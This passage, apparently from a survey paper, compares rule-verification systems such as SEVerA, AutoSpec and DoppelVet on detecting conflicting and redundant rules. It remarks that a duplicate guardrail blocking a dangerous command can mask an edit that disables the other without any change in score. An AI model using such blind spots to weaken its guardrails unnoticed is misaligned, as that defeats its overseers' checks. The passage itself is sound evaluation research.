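SEVerA comes closest to replacing the classic conflict check. If the postcondition requires exactly one of "refund" and "no_refund", a successful proof rules out both conflicts and missing answers for every valid input. The other systems would find a conflict only if one of their cases triggered it.

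Nobody reports using any of the six systems to search for redundant rules. AutoSpec favors fewer rules only to break ties, and Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues leave the merging of overlapping rules to future work. Redundant rules can hide errors from tests, as Preece warned. If two guardrails stop the same dangerous command, an edit that ruins one of them leaves AutoSpec's score unchanged.

AutoSpec and Agent Gym could add pairwise checks without much work, because their conditions are already in a form that a program can compare. Tang and colleagues' lessons and the customer-service lessons in DoppelVet are written in English, so somebody would have to translate them into formal rules or trust a language model to compare them.
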